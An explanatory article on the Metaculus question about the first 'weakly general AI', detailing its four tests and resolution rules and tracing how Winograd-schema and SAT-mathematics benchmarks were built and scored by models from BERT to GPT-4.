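# The four tests in the Metaculus "weakly general AI" question and how each was met

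## What the Metaculus question asks

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. Since January 2020, about 1,700 people have used it to forecast when someone will announce the first "weakly general" artificial intelligence. The term here means a single system that can do four things: pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

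Anyone can sign up. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a spread of probability over possible dates for a question about timing. They compete for points, and the site is not a prediction market, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community prediction, which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a question about timing, the median is the date by which the crowd gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the quartiles shown beside it are the dates for 25% and 75%.

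Each Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how it is answered. Metaculus resolves a question by closing it with an official answer, and forecasters then receive their scores. It can also resolve a question as ambiguous, which closes it without an answer, when nobody can determine the outcome. Forecasters who want a good score therefore have to predict the answer under the criteria, even if the title suggests something else. In this question, the criteria are narrower than the title.

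### Who asked it, and why

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* opened on Metaculus on 18 January 2020. The author is listed only as "Anthony". This is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, since a founder would be likely to have an account under just a first name and the subject is close to his other work. Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

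In a later interview with Filan (2025), host of the AXRP podcast, Aguirre said he started Metaculus alongside the institute because anyone who wants to steer the future needs some idea of what may happen in it. He said the forecasts themselves had been surprisingly little use to the institute. In his experience, whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision, but there is real value in defining the event so exactly that everyone agrees what it is. He made an exception for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human breadth. He thought people in AI safety do plan differently depending on whether the Metaculus date is 2030 or 2035.

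The author gave his reasons in 2020 in a preface to the criteria. A complete copy from March 2023 survives in an archive of news feeds, which labels it Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) and links back to Metaculus. He wrote that narrow AI systems could already recognise images and speech, translate and even drive, but that human-like general reasoning remained out of reach and experts disagreed widely about when it would arrive. In one survey he cited, half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. In another survey, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100. He hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the range considerably.

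That reasoning has a gap, because the surveys were about high-level machine intelligence and the Metaculus question is about something much more modest. A precise forecast of when one system will pass four particular tests is, by itself, weak evidence about when machines will match people at everything else.

### From "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI"

The author at first presented the four tests as a definition of AGI, and the modest label came later. Early forum posts quote the criteria as defining "an artificial general intelligence", where the 2023 copy defines an "AI system". Metaculus also still displays the question at an old web address containing the words "artificial general intelligence". That address is weak evidence by itself, because the same page also appears at an address ending in "agi arrival", which may never have been a title.

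Some readers objected that the criteria fell well short of what most people mean by AGI, and one wondered how many forecasters had read them in detail. Another wanted Metaculus to make its headlines match its specifications more closely. Metaculus now has a separate question with stricter criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which opened on 23 August 2020.

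The change of title is harder to date, but it probably happened between about spring 2022 and January 2023. In spring 2022, forum users still described the older question as a forecast of "the first AGI", though the change could have come earlier, since people often keep using an old name. By January 2023, the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), a futurist organisation, had reposted the question under its present title. The archived copy from March 2023 has a shorter heading, "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known", with the present title as a sentence in the body, so both forms were in use at about the same time.

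### The four tests

The author introduced the tests as "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". This describes their difficulty and does not add a fifth condition. It also slightly overstates how easy they are, since most candidates by definition do not reach a 75th percentile score, and many graduates would have to revise before sitting a school mathematics exam again. Still, where the wording leaves a standard open, the phrase helps show that the author had in mind ordinary competence across several different tasks.

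**The Turing test.** In a Turing test, judges converse by text with a machine and a human, called a confederate, whom they cannot see, and try to tell which is which. The system must be able to "reliably pass" a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a $25,000 award for a program that judges could not tell from a human in a text-only test. The prize was never awarded. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a page explaining the criteria, describes passing as convincing the judges that the human is the AI. When a judge has to choose between the two, this is equivalent to convincing the judge that the machine is the human.

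This criterion sets no conversation length, number of judges or pass rate, and relies on its reference to the Loebner prize for all three. The word "reliably" suggests that one lucky session would not be enough. The criterion also doesn't specify how expert the judges must be, although Metaculus administrators have read it as calling for an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

**Winograd schemas.** A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader uses knowledge of objects and containers to work out what "it" means.

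The system has to score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The question's example is WinoGrande, a large dataset of such problems published in 2019 and filtered to remove statistical clues. A comparable dataset also qualifies if people score at least 90% on it. Each item has two possible answers, so guessing would yield about 50%. The wording doesn't limit what the system may have seen in training or rule out fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of the task.

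The **SAT** is a standardised exam that many American colleges use in admissions, with a mathematics section scored from 200 to 800. The system must reach the 75th percentile of the students who sat the exam in the same year. The author gave 600 as the equivalent score in 2016, but the required score can vary with the year of the exam. The exam must date from about 2015 to 2020, and the system must take the "full" mathematics section rather than selected questions. It must also work from images of the pages, without anyone typing out the equations or describing the diagrams for it.

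The 2023 copy also requires that the system's training data contain "less than ten SAT exams", though it allows training on other mathematics problems that are "arguably distinct" from the SAT. Copies from February and March 2026 no longer contain this limit, so it was removed between March 2023 and February 2026. A high score is now enough, as long as the system worked from images. Before the change, someone also had to establish how many SAT exams were in the training data, which is hard for a model trained on a large share of the public internet.

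**Montezuma's Revenge** is a 1980s game in which the player guides an explorer through an underground temple, climbing ladders, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding creatures and traps. The player usually loses a life after a wrong step, and can play correctly for long stretches without scoring any points. The system must "learn" the game and explore all 24 rooms.

The system may use "just visual inputs and standard controls", so it has to play from the screen with the moves available to a human player, and its developers cannot feed it the explorer's position from the console's memory. It must learn from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The limit applies to the amount of play, not the time elapsed, because a computer can run the game much faster than a person can play it. At the Atari's rate of about 60 frames (screen images) a second, 100 hours is about 21.6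 million frames. The author did not specify whether a system is allowed to know about the game beforehand, for instance from having read a walkthrough. That was a remote worry in 2020, but it is a real one for a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### One system

All four abilities must belong to "a single unified software system". The author used "unified" to mean integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress in words and identify objects while it plays the game. He wanted to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not really to require introspection as an extra ability.

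Without this clause, the question's requirements would be much easier to meet. A developer could put a chatbot, a pronoun resolver, a program for exam questions and a game-playing agent behind one menu and announce a weakly general AI. The clause rules that out, but it doesn't define how much integration is enough when a system calls on separate tools or components. Explaining an answer and naming objects on a screen are examples of integration, but the author left the threshold to whoever settles the question.

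### How the question can be settled

In the copy credited to Our World in Data, the question can resolve in two ways. One is "direct demonstration of such a system achieving the above criteria". The other is a "confident" and "credible" assurance from the developers that a system they have already built could meet the criteria. A panel decides only "in case of contention", by "a majority vote of the question author and two AI experts", whom the author chooses "in good faith".

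According to a copy of its text, the stronger question resolves through a demonstration, a developers' statement, or the judgement of a special committee made up in the same way, "whichever comes first". The committee could therefore act even if no developer had claimed anything. In the weaker question, as it stood in March 2023, the panel only settles a dispute about a given system, so somebody has to have put a system forward. The weaker question's clause may have changed since, as the SAT criterion did.

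The panel also fits poorly with the site's own rules. In its guidance for question writers, Metaculus reserves resolution for its administrators and tells writers not to give that authority to themselves or other users. It also rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. Four tests and a judgement about unity would surely take longer. It is not clear whether the panel's vote would bind the administrators in a dispute or only advise them. The author would have one of the panel's three votes and would have chosen the other two panelists.

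Anyone can run the four tests, whatever their faults. Relying entirely on expert opinion has other problems. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, an online market set up around the Metaculus forecast, was to pay out if weak AGI had been achieved and "industry experts" agreed that it had. One commenter declined to bet on those terms because they considered industry experts biased.

A system can qualify without anyone having run the tests on it, because the criteria concern what it is "able to" do. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 700 on SAT mathematics from page images, gets 93% on WinoGrande and passes a suitable Turing test, but nobody has ever connected it to Montezuma's Revenge. The model may well be able to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play, in which case it meets the criteria on the day of its release. But Metaculus could not resolve the question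 without either a demonstration or a confident statement from the developers that the model could do it. The missing result would not show that the model fails, since the company may have had no commercial reason to try a forty-year-old game. The question's title suggests a slightly stricter standard, since it refers to a system "devised, tested, and publicly announced", but the settlement clause accepts the developers' word in place of a test.

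The question resolves to the date when the system "and its capabilities" were first publicly described, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. If a hobbyist tested a model on the Atari game a year after the model's release and it succeeded, the question might resolve to the date of the original announcement, and Metaculus would score forecasters against that date. This depends on what counts as describing the capabilities. A launch report that never mentions Atari games describes the system, but arguably not the ability that met the last of the four tests.

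The question was still open on Metaculus in June 2026. The community prediction then had a median of 23 June 2028, with quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032. The question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200.

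## The Winograd schema test

AI systems had already reached 90% on the original set of Winograd schemas when the Metaculus question opened in January 2020. That is probably why its author asked for a "robust version" of the test and named WinoGrande as an example. The best published score on WinoGrande was then about 79%, and the question requires 90%.

### The city councilmen

Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis on language contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" in place of "feared." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second, and most probably don't notice that they have made a choice.

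*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the difference to what readers know about permits and protests. As with the trophy and the suitcase, grammar does not explain it. A council that fears violence from a group has a reason to refuse it a permit, but a group's own fear of violence is rarely a reason to refuse it one. If the group advocates violence, the council again has a reason to refuse, but the councilmen's own support for violence would make little sense as a reason.

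In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of such pairs. He thought it would measure understanding better than the Turing test, because every question has a right answer and a program gains nothing by pretending to be human. He ruled out pairs with easier clues, so that a program would need knowledge of the world to answer. In one rejected example, some women stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", and a program only has to know that pills cannot be pregnant. In another, a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", and a program could pick the car just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text.

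The pairing keeps programs from scoring well with cruder strategies, such as always choosing the nearest noun. That strategy is right on one version of each sentence and wrong on the other. The examiner picks one version at random, so a program using it would score about 50% overall. People should score close to 100%.

Levesque argued that if grammar, word categories and word associations cannot produce the answer, a program that gets it right must know something about councils, suitcases or whatever the sentence describes. The argument fails if there is a shortcut nobody thought of. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and machines, made this objection as early as February 2011, in an email to Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who wrote most of the schemas. He expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding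 of language.

### The 2016 contest

The challenge has run as a contest only once, on 11 July 2016, at a large AI conference. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes two rounds. The first used 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published books and articles, because collecting such examples is easier than writing schemas. In one, from a children's book, a donkey wished that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did", and the program had to work out that "it" was the wart. The second round would have used halves of real schemas.

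Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 to any program that scored at least 90% in both rounds and came within five points of human performance. Beforehand, the organisers tested a larger pool of problems on people and kept the most reliable ones. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that the 21 participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time on the larger pool.

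Four teams entered six systems. The best score on the day was 48%, or 29 out of 60. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had caused one team's systems to mishandle a handful of questions, and with corrected files two of those systems scored 58%, which the organisers now give as the winning score. Even 58% is weak evidence of any ability, because most of the questions had two possible answers, and random guessing on 60 such questions would score at least that well about one time in eight. No team qualified for the second round, so the organisers did not hold it, and nobody won a prize.

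The organisers planned another contest for 2018. Their website, Commonsense Reasoning, describes it only as "offered" that year and says Nuance has since ended its sponsorship and withdrawn the prize. Their later page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, confirms that the contest ran once.

In June 2018 a Metaculus user named Anthony, the name that also appears on the weakly general AI question, asked *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*. The community prediction from 77 forecasters was 88.7%. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 31 December 2020, almost certainly because no contest had been held.

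The weakly general AI question does not have this weakness, at least for its pronoun test, because it refers to a dataset that anyone can download and run. However, no independent examiner gives the test. The scores come from each system's developers or from researchers who test it, and they do not all use the same procedure.

### From 72.5% to 90.1%

After 2016, researchers mostly measured progress using a fixed set of 273 sentences written largely by Davis. In 2018, the best score on the set was about 64%.

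In May 2019 Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues reached 72.5% in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, using BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They hid the pronoun, used BERT to estimate how likely each of the two candidates was to fill the gap, and took the likelier one as the answer. They also fine-tuned BERT on about 1,300 similar problems written by students and on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in which a noun occurs twice and the second occurrence is hidden.

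Fine-tuning on the students' problems alone raised BERT's score from 61.9% to 71.4%, and including the millions of Wikipedia sentences added only about another point.

The result was also less solid than it looked. In nearly half of the 273 problems, the two parties can be switched and the sentence still makes sense, but the right answer should switch too. The model scored 73% on the original versions and 71% on the switched ones, but it correctly changed its answer in only 55% of cases. It was often right about one version of a problem and wrong about the other, which would rarely happen with a reader who understood the sentence.

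By November 2019 the record was 90.1%, up nearly 18 points in six months. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reached this score in *WinoGrande* (2019) by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text, on their own new dataset. When they fine-tuned it on the students' problems instead, it scored 83.1%. They also tested people, who scored 96.5% on the same sentences. An earlier study had put human accuracy at 92.1%.

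Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the old problems contained clues their writers had not noticed, so they did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Other researchers had already found that 37 of the 273 sentences, or about 14%, could be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

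### Building WinoGrande

WinoGrande was an attempt to make the test much larger and harder to game. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents for each pair of sentences. Every pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, to stop workers from returning to the same few topics. The sentences were 15 to 30 words long, and the two in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words. Each sentence had a blank in place of the pronoun, and the task was to choose which of two names or nouns belonged there.

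The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most checkers picked the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words right around the blank did not reveal the answer. About 53,000 passed.

People can spot that "race car" goes with "fast", but they are unlikely to see a pattern that emerges only over thousands of questions. The researchers wrote a filtering program, AFLITE, to find such patterns. It works as follows:

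1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
2. They used this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 embeddings, to predict which option was correct. Each classifier then made predictions for the questions outside its own selection.
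4. They gave every question a score, equal to the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%, and went back to step 3. They stopped when a round removed fewer than 500.

The classifiers were linear, so they could only multiply the numbers by fixed weights and add them up. If most of them got a question right, its embedding probably contained an easy clue. In one pair that the filter removed, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, and the reader has to say which of them was "very weak" or "very strong". The clue is that the negative word goes with the person in the negative half of the sentence. In a pair that survived, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the reader has to say who had less time to get ready for school. "Less" does not match either name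 in tone, so the reader has to compare the waking times.

The filter may also have discarded some questions that RoBERTa could solve without relying on shortcuts, because the embeddings came from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task. That would make the remaining questions especially hard for RoBERTa and similar models, but not necessarily a purer test of common sense.

After filtering, 12,282 questions remained: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,767 for the final test. The researchers kept the final test answers private and released the roughly 31,000 rejected questions as extra training material.

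People scored 94.0% on the test questions, based on the majority vote of three workers. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. Its score fell to 50% when it was given only the text close to the blank, which suggests that the checks against simple word association had worked.

According to a footnote in the paper, however, RoBERTa did no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 questions that passed the filter. It reached 79.1% after training on the full set, including the questions that the filter had rejected. Lack of data does not explain the difference, because RoBERTa reached almost 75% after training on about 10,000 questions picked at random from the full set. It may have relied on the kind of clue that AFLITE was supposed to remove, if enough of those clues remained in the test. Or the filter may have removed the examples from which a model could most easily learn the task.

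### The first scores above 90%

A fine-tuned model passed 90% on WinoGrande about two years after the dataset appeared. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, scored 89.4% in 2020. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) then reported a score of 91.3% for UNICORN, a large version of the language model T5 trained on five other datasets of common-sense questions and then on WinoGrande itself.

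The UNICORN paper gives 86.6% for WinoGrande, which is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the amount of training data. This figure includes the model's results after training on much less data, so it is lower than the model's accuracy of 91.3%, which appears in the results table of Kocijan and colleagues. HyperAI's collection of published scores, *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, also gives 91.3% and lists a later fine-tuned model, ST-MoE-32B, at 96.1%, which is above the human score.

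UNICORN's result meets the Winograd criterion taken alone, since Metaculus allows fine-tuning. But one system has to pass all four tests, and UNICORN specializes in common-sense questions. For the question as a whole, the more useful scores come from general models that see a few worked examples in the prompt and have no special training for the test.

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, did not meet this criterion, though people who discuss the question often say it did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model, reports that GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original 273 sentences with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. On WinoGrande, the corresponding scores were 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7%, so even the best of these was more than 12 points too low.

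The error is easy to understand, since 89.7% rounds to 90%. GPT-3 gave 245 correct answers out of 273, one fewer than it needed. But the original set is a poor candidate for the "robust version" that the question calls for. RoBERTa had already scored 90.1% on it before the question opened, and the question's author is unlikely to have set a test that an existing system had passed. Brown and colleagues also found some of the 273 sentences in GPT-3's training data, although they judged that this had little effect on the score.

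GPT-4, released in 2023, came much closer, scoring 87.5% on WinoGrande when given a handful of examples. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 88.5% in 2024, according to HyperAI, which was also just below the threshold.

It is harder to say which general model first passed 90%. Wizwand, another site that gathers benchmark results, lists 92.66% as the best accuracy with five examples, but its summary doesn't include the model or date, so the figure is thin evidence that any particular system passed. The leading models of 2026 very likely can, since Claude 3 Opus was only a point and a half short and general models have improved a great deal since.

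### What "robust" requires

In the Metaculus wording, "robust" describes the test, not the system. The criterion does not require a system to keep its score when someone rewrites the questions. A stricter reader could argue that a test is robust only if a system cannot pass it by exploiting flaws, and there is good evidence that WinoGrande has such flaws.

In one of several examples from Kocijan and colleagues, a waiter fails to cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, which the sentence already states. Another question asks which of two patients has "terrible nerves" when one of them has anxiety, so word association is enough to answer it. By their count, more than half of the filtered questions had also lost their twin, because AFLITE often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Those questions lack the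 protection that pairing was meant to provide.

They conclude more broadly that the challenge succeeded in being easy for people and possible for examiners to mark, but failed as a test of common sense. This admission is more persuasive because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to create the challenge. They say they had wrongly assumed that a machine must solve the problems in the way that people seem to. They also report that models which chose the right answer often could not identify the right explanation for it. This matters for the Metaculus question because its author wanted a unified system to be able to explain its reasoning on a schema. Chatbots now offer such explanations on request, so the objection is much weaker than it was.

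*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models score as well on WinoGrande when the questions are reworded. The researchers paraphrased the validation questions so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. Five language models proposed paraphrases, and the researchers chose the best one for each question and corrected 433 by hand. The paraphrases were meant to keep the original meaning, so a model that understood the original question should also have got the paraphrase right.

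All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the paraphrases. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and its largest OPT model fell from 69% to 58%. Google's Gemma 2 models lost between 6 and 10 points.

Models might have scored well because their training data contained the test questions, a problem called contamination. Gevers and colleagues searched two public training datasets and found none of the validation questions in one and 22 (1.7%) in the other, most of them quoted as examples in academic papers. Models trained on the second dataset did not do significantly better on those 22 questions. OpenAI checked a sample of 1,000 questions for GPT-4 and found that about 0.9% were contaminated.

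The original schemas have leaked much more widely, and one of the two collections contains 58% of them. After paraphrasing, the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 original schemas, and from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande test questions, whose answers are private. Memorization therefore probably inflates scores on the original schemas but explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Developers may still have used WinoGrande questions in later stages of training, which a search of the initial training text would not reveal.

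The drop on WinoGrande may be due as much to the scoring as to the models. For the original questions, the researchers inserted each option into the blank and measured the probability the model assigned to the words that followed. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself. They acknowledge that this change could account for some of the drop. Their method also gave the largest Gemma 2 model only 66% on the original questions, below a smaller model in the same family and far below the 83.7% that its developers reported. Three annotators also checked 100 of the paraphrases and unanimously accepted only 85, so some of the new sentences may have been harder to read.

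None of the models in the study had scored 90% to begin with. An 8-point fall would take a model from 92% to 84%, but weaker models are a poor guide to how far a stronger one would fall. A system that really understood the sentences might not fall at all. The study is good evidence that ordinary WinoGrande scores overstate what the models of 2022 to 2024 could do, but it is little evidence about the best models of 2026.

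Gevers and colleagues also removed 82 of the 1,267 validation questions (about 6.5%) as faulty and set aside another 22 that one annotator doubted. Some had grammatical errors, and others were too easy because word association gave the answer. A score of 90% is still possible, because a perfect reader would score 93.5% even if the official answer were wrong in all 82 cases. If the rest of the dataset is of similar quality, faulty questions also cannot account for all of the 12.5% that GPT-4 got wrong.

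### Has a system passed?

As worded, this criterion had been met by March 2021, when UNICORN scored 91.3%, above the threshold, on the dataset the question's author had named. A reader who wants proof of common sense can reasonably reject that result, but the criterion requires only a score. The objections about paraphrasing and hidden clues would matter more if the author had left the choice of test entirely open.

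The rest of the question requires a general model. Among general models, GPT-3 clearly failed this test and GPT-4 fell just short. Later models have very probably passed, though the date is uncertain. Anyone with access to a current model could remove most of the remaining doubt by testing it on the 1,267 validation questions and publishing its answers.

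## The SAT mathematics test

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in March 2023, about 100 points more than the Metaculus question requires. However, OpenAI gave it the questions as text and only the figures as images, whereas the Metaculus question requires a system to work from images of the exam pages. Later models can very probably do that, but there seems to be no published score for a complete section taken that way.

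### The exam and its percentiles

The SAT changed in March 2016, so exams from "circa 2015-2020" include two versions. The newer mathematics section has 58 questions, some of which students answer without a calculator. They choose from four options on 45 questions and write in a number on the other 13. Some questions include a figure, such as a triangle or a graph. A chart converts the number of correct answers to the final score, and a student typically needs about two-thirds of the questions right to score 600. The older section had 54 questions, and students lost a quarter of a point for each wrong multiple-choice answer.

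The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT, publishes two kinds of percentile, which it explains in a leaflet for 2019–20. One compares a student with members of the last three graduating classes who took the exam. The other compares the student with a sample weighted to represent all American students in the last two years of high school, including those who would never take the SAT. On the leaflet's sample score report, a mathematics score of 520 is at the 49th percentile of SAT takers but the 57th of all students. The Metaculus author asked for a comparison with students who took the exam that year, which suggests the first kind, where reaching a given percentile requires a higher score.

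The author's statement that the 75th percentile was 600 in 2016 is close but not exact for either version of the exam. The College Board's *2016 College-Bound Seniors State Profile Report* (2016) puts the national 75th percentile for the older exam at 590. On the newer exam, a score of 600 was only at the 73rd percentile in 2016, according to tables compiled by PrepScholar, a test-preparation company, so a student needed 610. The figure of 600 is correct for some other years. The College Board's *SAT Percentile Ranks* (2013) lists it at the 75th percentile of the older exam, and PrepScholar's tables do the same for the newer exam in every year from 2018 to 2022.

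The definition of a percentile also changed. The older tables count only the students who scored lower, while the newer ones also count those with the same score. By the older definition, a 600 in 2018–2020 would be at about the 72nd percentile. None of this moves the required score by more than about 10 points, much less than the 30 points either way that the College Board expects a student's score to vary between sittings.

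American students now take a digital SAT, in which the difficulty of the second half depends on how they did in the first. The College Board says in *SAT School Day Understanding Scores* that the digital test's content is similar but not identical to the paper test's. A model's score on the digital test would therefore be good evidence of ability, but the Metaculus question, read strictly, requires the paper test.

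### GeoS, a program for geometry questions

Before large language models could do this kind of mathematics, researchers wrote programs for particular types of question. *Solving Geometry Problems* (Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2015) introduced GeoS, which answered SAT plane geometry questions that came with a diagram.

One example in the GeoS paper shows a triangle ABC with a line DE drawn across it, parallel to AC. The question gives the lengths of DB, AD and DE as 4, 8 and 5, and asks for the length of AC. GeoS first turned the wording into a list of possible statements and scored how well each one fitted the text. It gave 0.91 to the correct statement that AC is parallel to DE, but also 0.74 to the false statement that AC is parallel to DB. It then measured the lines in the diagram, where AC and DB are clearly not parallel, and gave the false statement only 0.02.

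GeoS kept the set of statements that best fitted the text and the diagram together. It then tested whether each of the five answer options could be consistent with all the lengths and angles. In this case AB is 12, which is three times DB, so AC must be three times DE, and the answer is 15. If more than one option worked, or none did, GeoS left the question blank.

GeoS answered 27 of 55 official SAT questions correctly, got one wrong and left 27 blank, which gave it a score of 49% after the penalty for the wrong answer. The median student also gets about half the available points, but on the whole mathematics section, most of which GeoS could not attempt. GeoS scored just 5% without the diagrams and 10% without its analysis of the text. It could not solve one question in which a sheet of paper covered part of a polygon, because it could not work out that the polygon continued underneath.

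Seo and colleagues called the questions "unaltered", but they gave GeoS the wording as text and the correct readings of the diagram labels. A program working from the exam pages would have to read both the wording and the labels itself.

### GPT-4's score of 700

GPT-4 could attempt the whole section, and OpenAI had not built it for geometry or for the SAT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company did no specific training for the exams it used as tests. GPT-4 scored 700, at about the 89th percentile. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 590, at about the 70th. That is one step below 600, and a student who scored 590 could easily reach 600 on another day.

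OpenAI got its exams either from official past papers or from practice tests in study guides for 2022–23, and does not specify which it used for SAT mathematics. It obtained two versions of each multiple-choice exam, refined its procedure on one and used the other once for the final score. The prompt included solved examples from a similar exam. OpenAI converted the number of correct answers into a score using a chart from an official sample SAT, so the 700 is an estimate. The exam may also be slightly too recent for the Metaculus question, but neither problem could plausibly account for a 100-point margin.

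The test also seems to have covered the full section, since OpenAI lists 58 questions. It labels them all multiple choice, but on a real exam students write in 13 of the answers. OpenAI may have used the label loosely, or it may have added answer choices to those 13 questions, which would have made them easier.

OpenAI checked for contamination, as it did with WinoGrande. It removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched for them in the text used for GPT-4's initial training. It found matches for four of the 58 questions, all of which GPT-4 had answered correctly. Without those questions, GPT-4's score fell from 710 to 700, and OpenAI reported the lower figure. The search can miss questions reworded even slightly, and OpenAI did not search the data from later stages of training. But GPT-4 got 47 of the other 54 questions right,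 so memorization could explain a passing score only if it were far more common than the search indicated.

### What "just images of the exam pages" adds

A made-up question shows why the form of the input matters. Suppose the exam asks, "In the figure above, lines *p* and *q* are parallel. What is the value of *x*?" In the figure, a third line crosses both. One angle at *p*, the upper line, is labeled (2*x* + 10)°, and one angle at *q* is labeled 70°.

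Finding *x* requires knowing where the two angles are, because the wording and the two labels are not enough. If both angles are above their lines and to the right of the crossing line, they are equal, so 2*x* + 10 = 70 and *x* is 30. If the first angle is instead below *p*, with the second still above *q* on the same side, they add up to 180°, so 2*x* + 10 = 110 and *x* is 50. A careful exam writer would include both 30 and 50 as options.

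If someone types out the question and describes the position of each angle, only some easy algebra remains. A system given an image of the page has to find the question, match it with the right figure, read the small labels and see which angle each one marks. It also has to read the equations in questions that have no figure, where mistaking an exponent for an ordinary number would change the answer.

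OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions as text with the images inserted, so GPT-4 had to interpret the figures but did not have to read the questions or equations from a page. The test therefore did not meet the Metaculus requirement for images, though it met the one for the score and, very probably, the one for the full section.

The figures made little difference to GPT-4's score. When OpenAI ran it without images, replacing each figure with a meaningless file name, it scored 690. That is 10 points lower than with images, probably a difference of one question. The image requirement therefore mostly adds the task of reading print and mathematical notation.

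GPT-4 may already have been able to do that in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model handled documents containing text, photographs and diagrams about as well as it handled plain text, but published no SAT score from scanned pages to support this general claim.

A separate Metaculus question asked whether an AI system would "do credibly well on a full math SAT exam by 2025". Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows that the question was still unresolved in December 2024, with 394 forecasters putting the chance at 70%. Metaculus had therefore not resolved even this narrower question 21 months after GPT-4's result was published. Doubts about how OpenAI ran the test may have caused the delay, or perhaps nobody had got round to resolving the question.

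Developers have had little reason to fill the gap since then. People now routinely upload photographs of mathematics problems to chatbots, and an exam on which GPT-4 scored 700 is too easy to distinguish between newer models.

### Fewer than ten SAT exams

The question formerly allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that suited programs like GeoS. Its developers collected and labelled all 67 of its training questions themselves, barely more than one exam's worth, and could have listed every one.

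A large language model trained on the web would almost certainly have broken the limit unless its developers had filtered out the exams. The College Board offers complete practice exams free online, and other sites copy them or discuss individual questions. A commenter on the online market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that every current model had seen SAT questions and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus.

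The four matches that OpenAI found support the first half of that guess, but they don't show how many exams GPT-4 had seen, because OpenAI searched only for questions from the exam it was about to use. To show that a model had met the limit, a developer would need to search for every SAT exam that might have leaked, including reworded copies. It would also have to decide how to count half an exam, or one exam copied to a hundred websites. Outsiders could not do this search for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose how it had put together the training data.

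A developer could have met the limit by training a model only on a published collection of text with SAT material removed. Other mathematics problems were allowed, so the two well-known sets that OpenAI included in GPT-4's training would not have broken the limit. But no leading developer is known to have filtered out SAT exams. If the limit had stayed, this test might have remained in dispute indefinitely, however good the models became at mathematics.

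### Much harder mathematics

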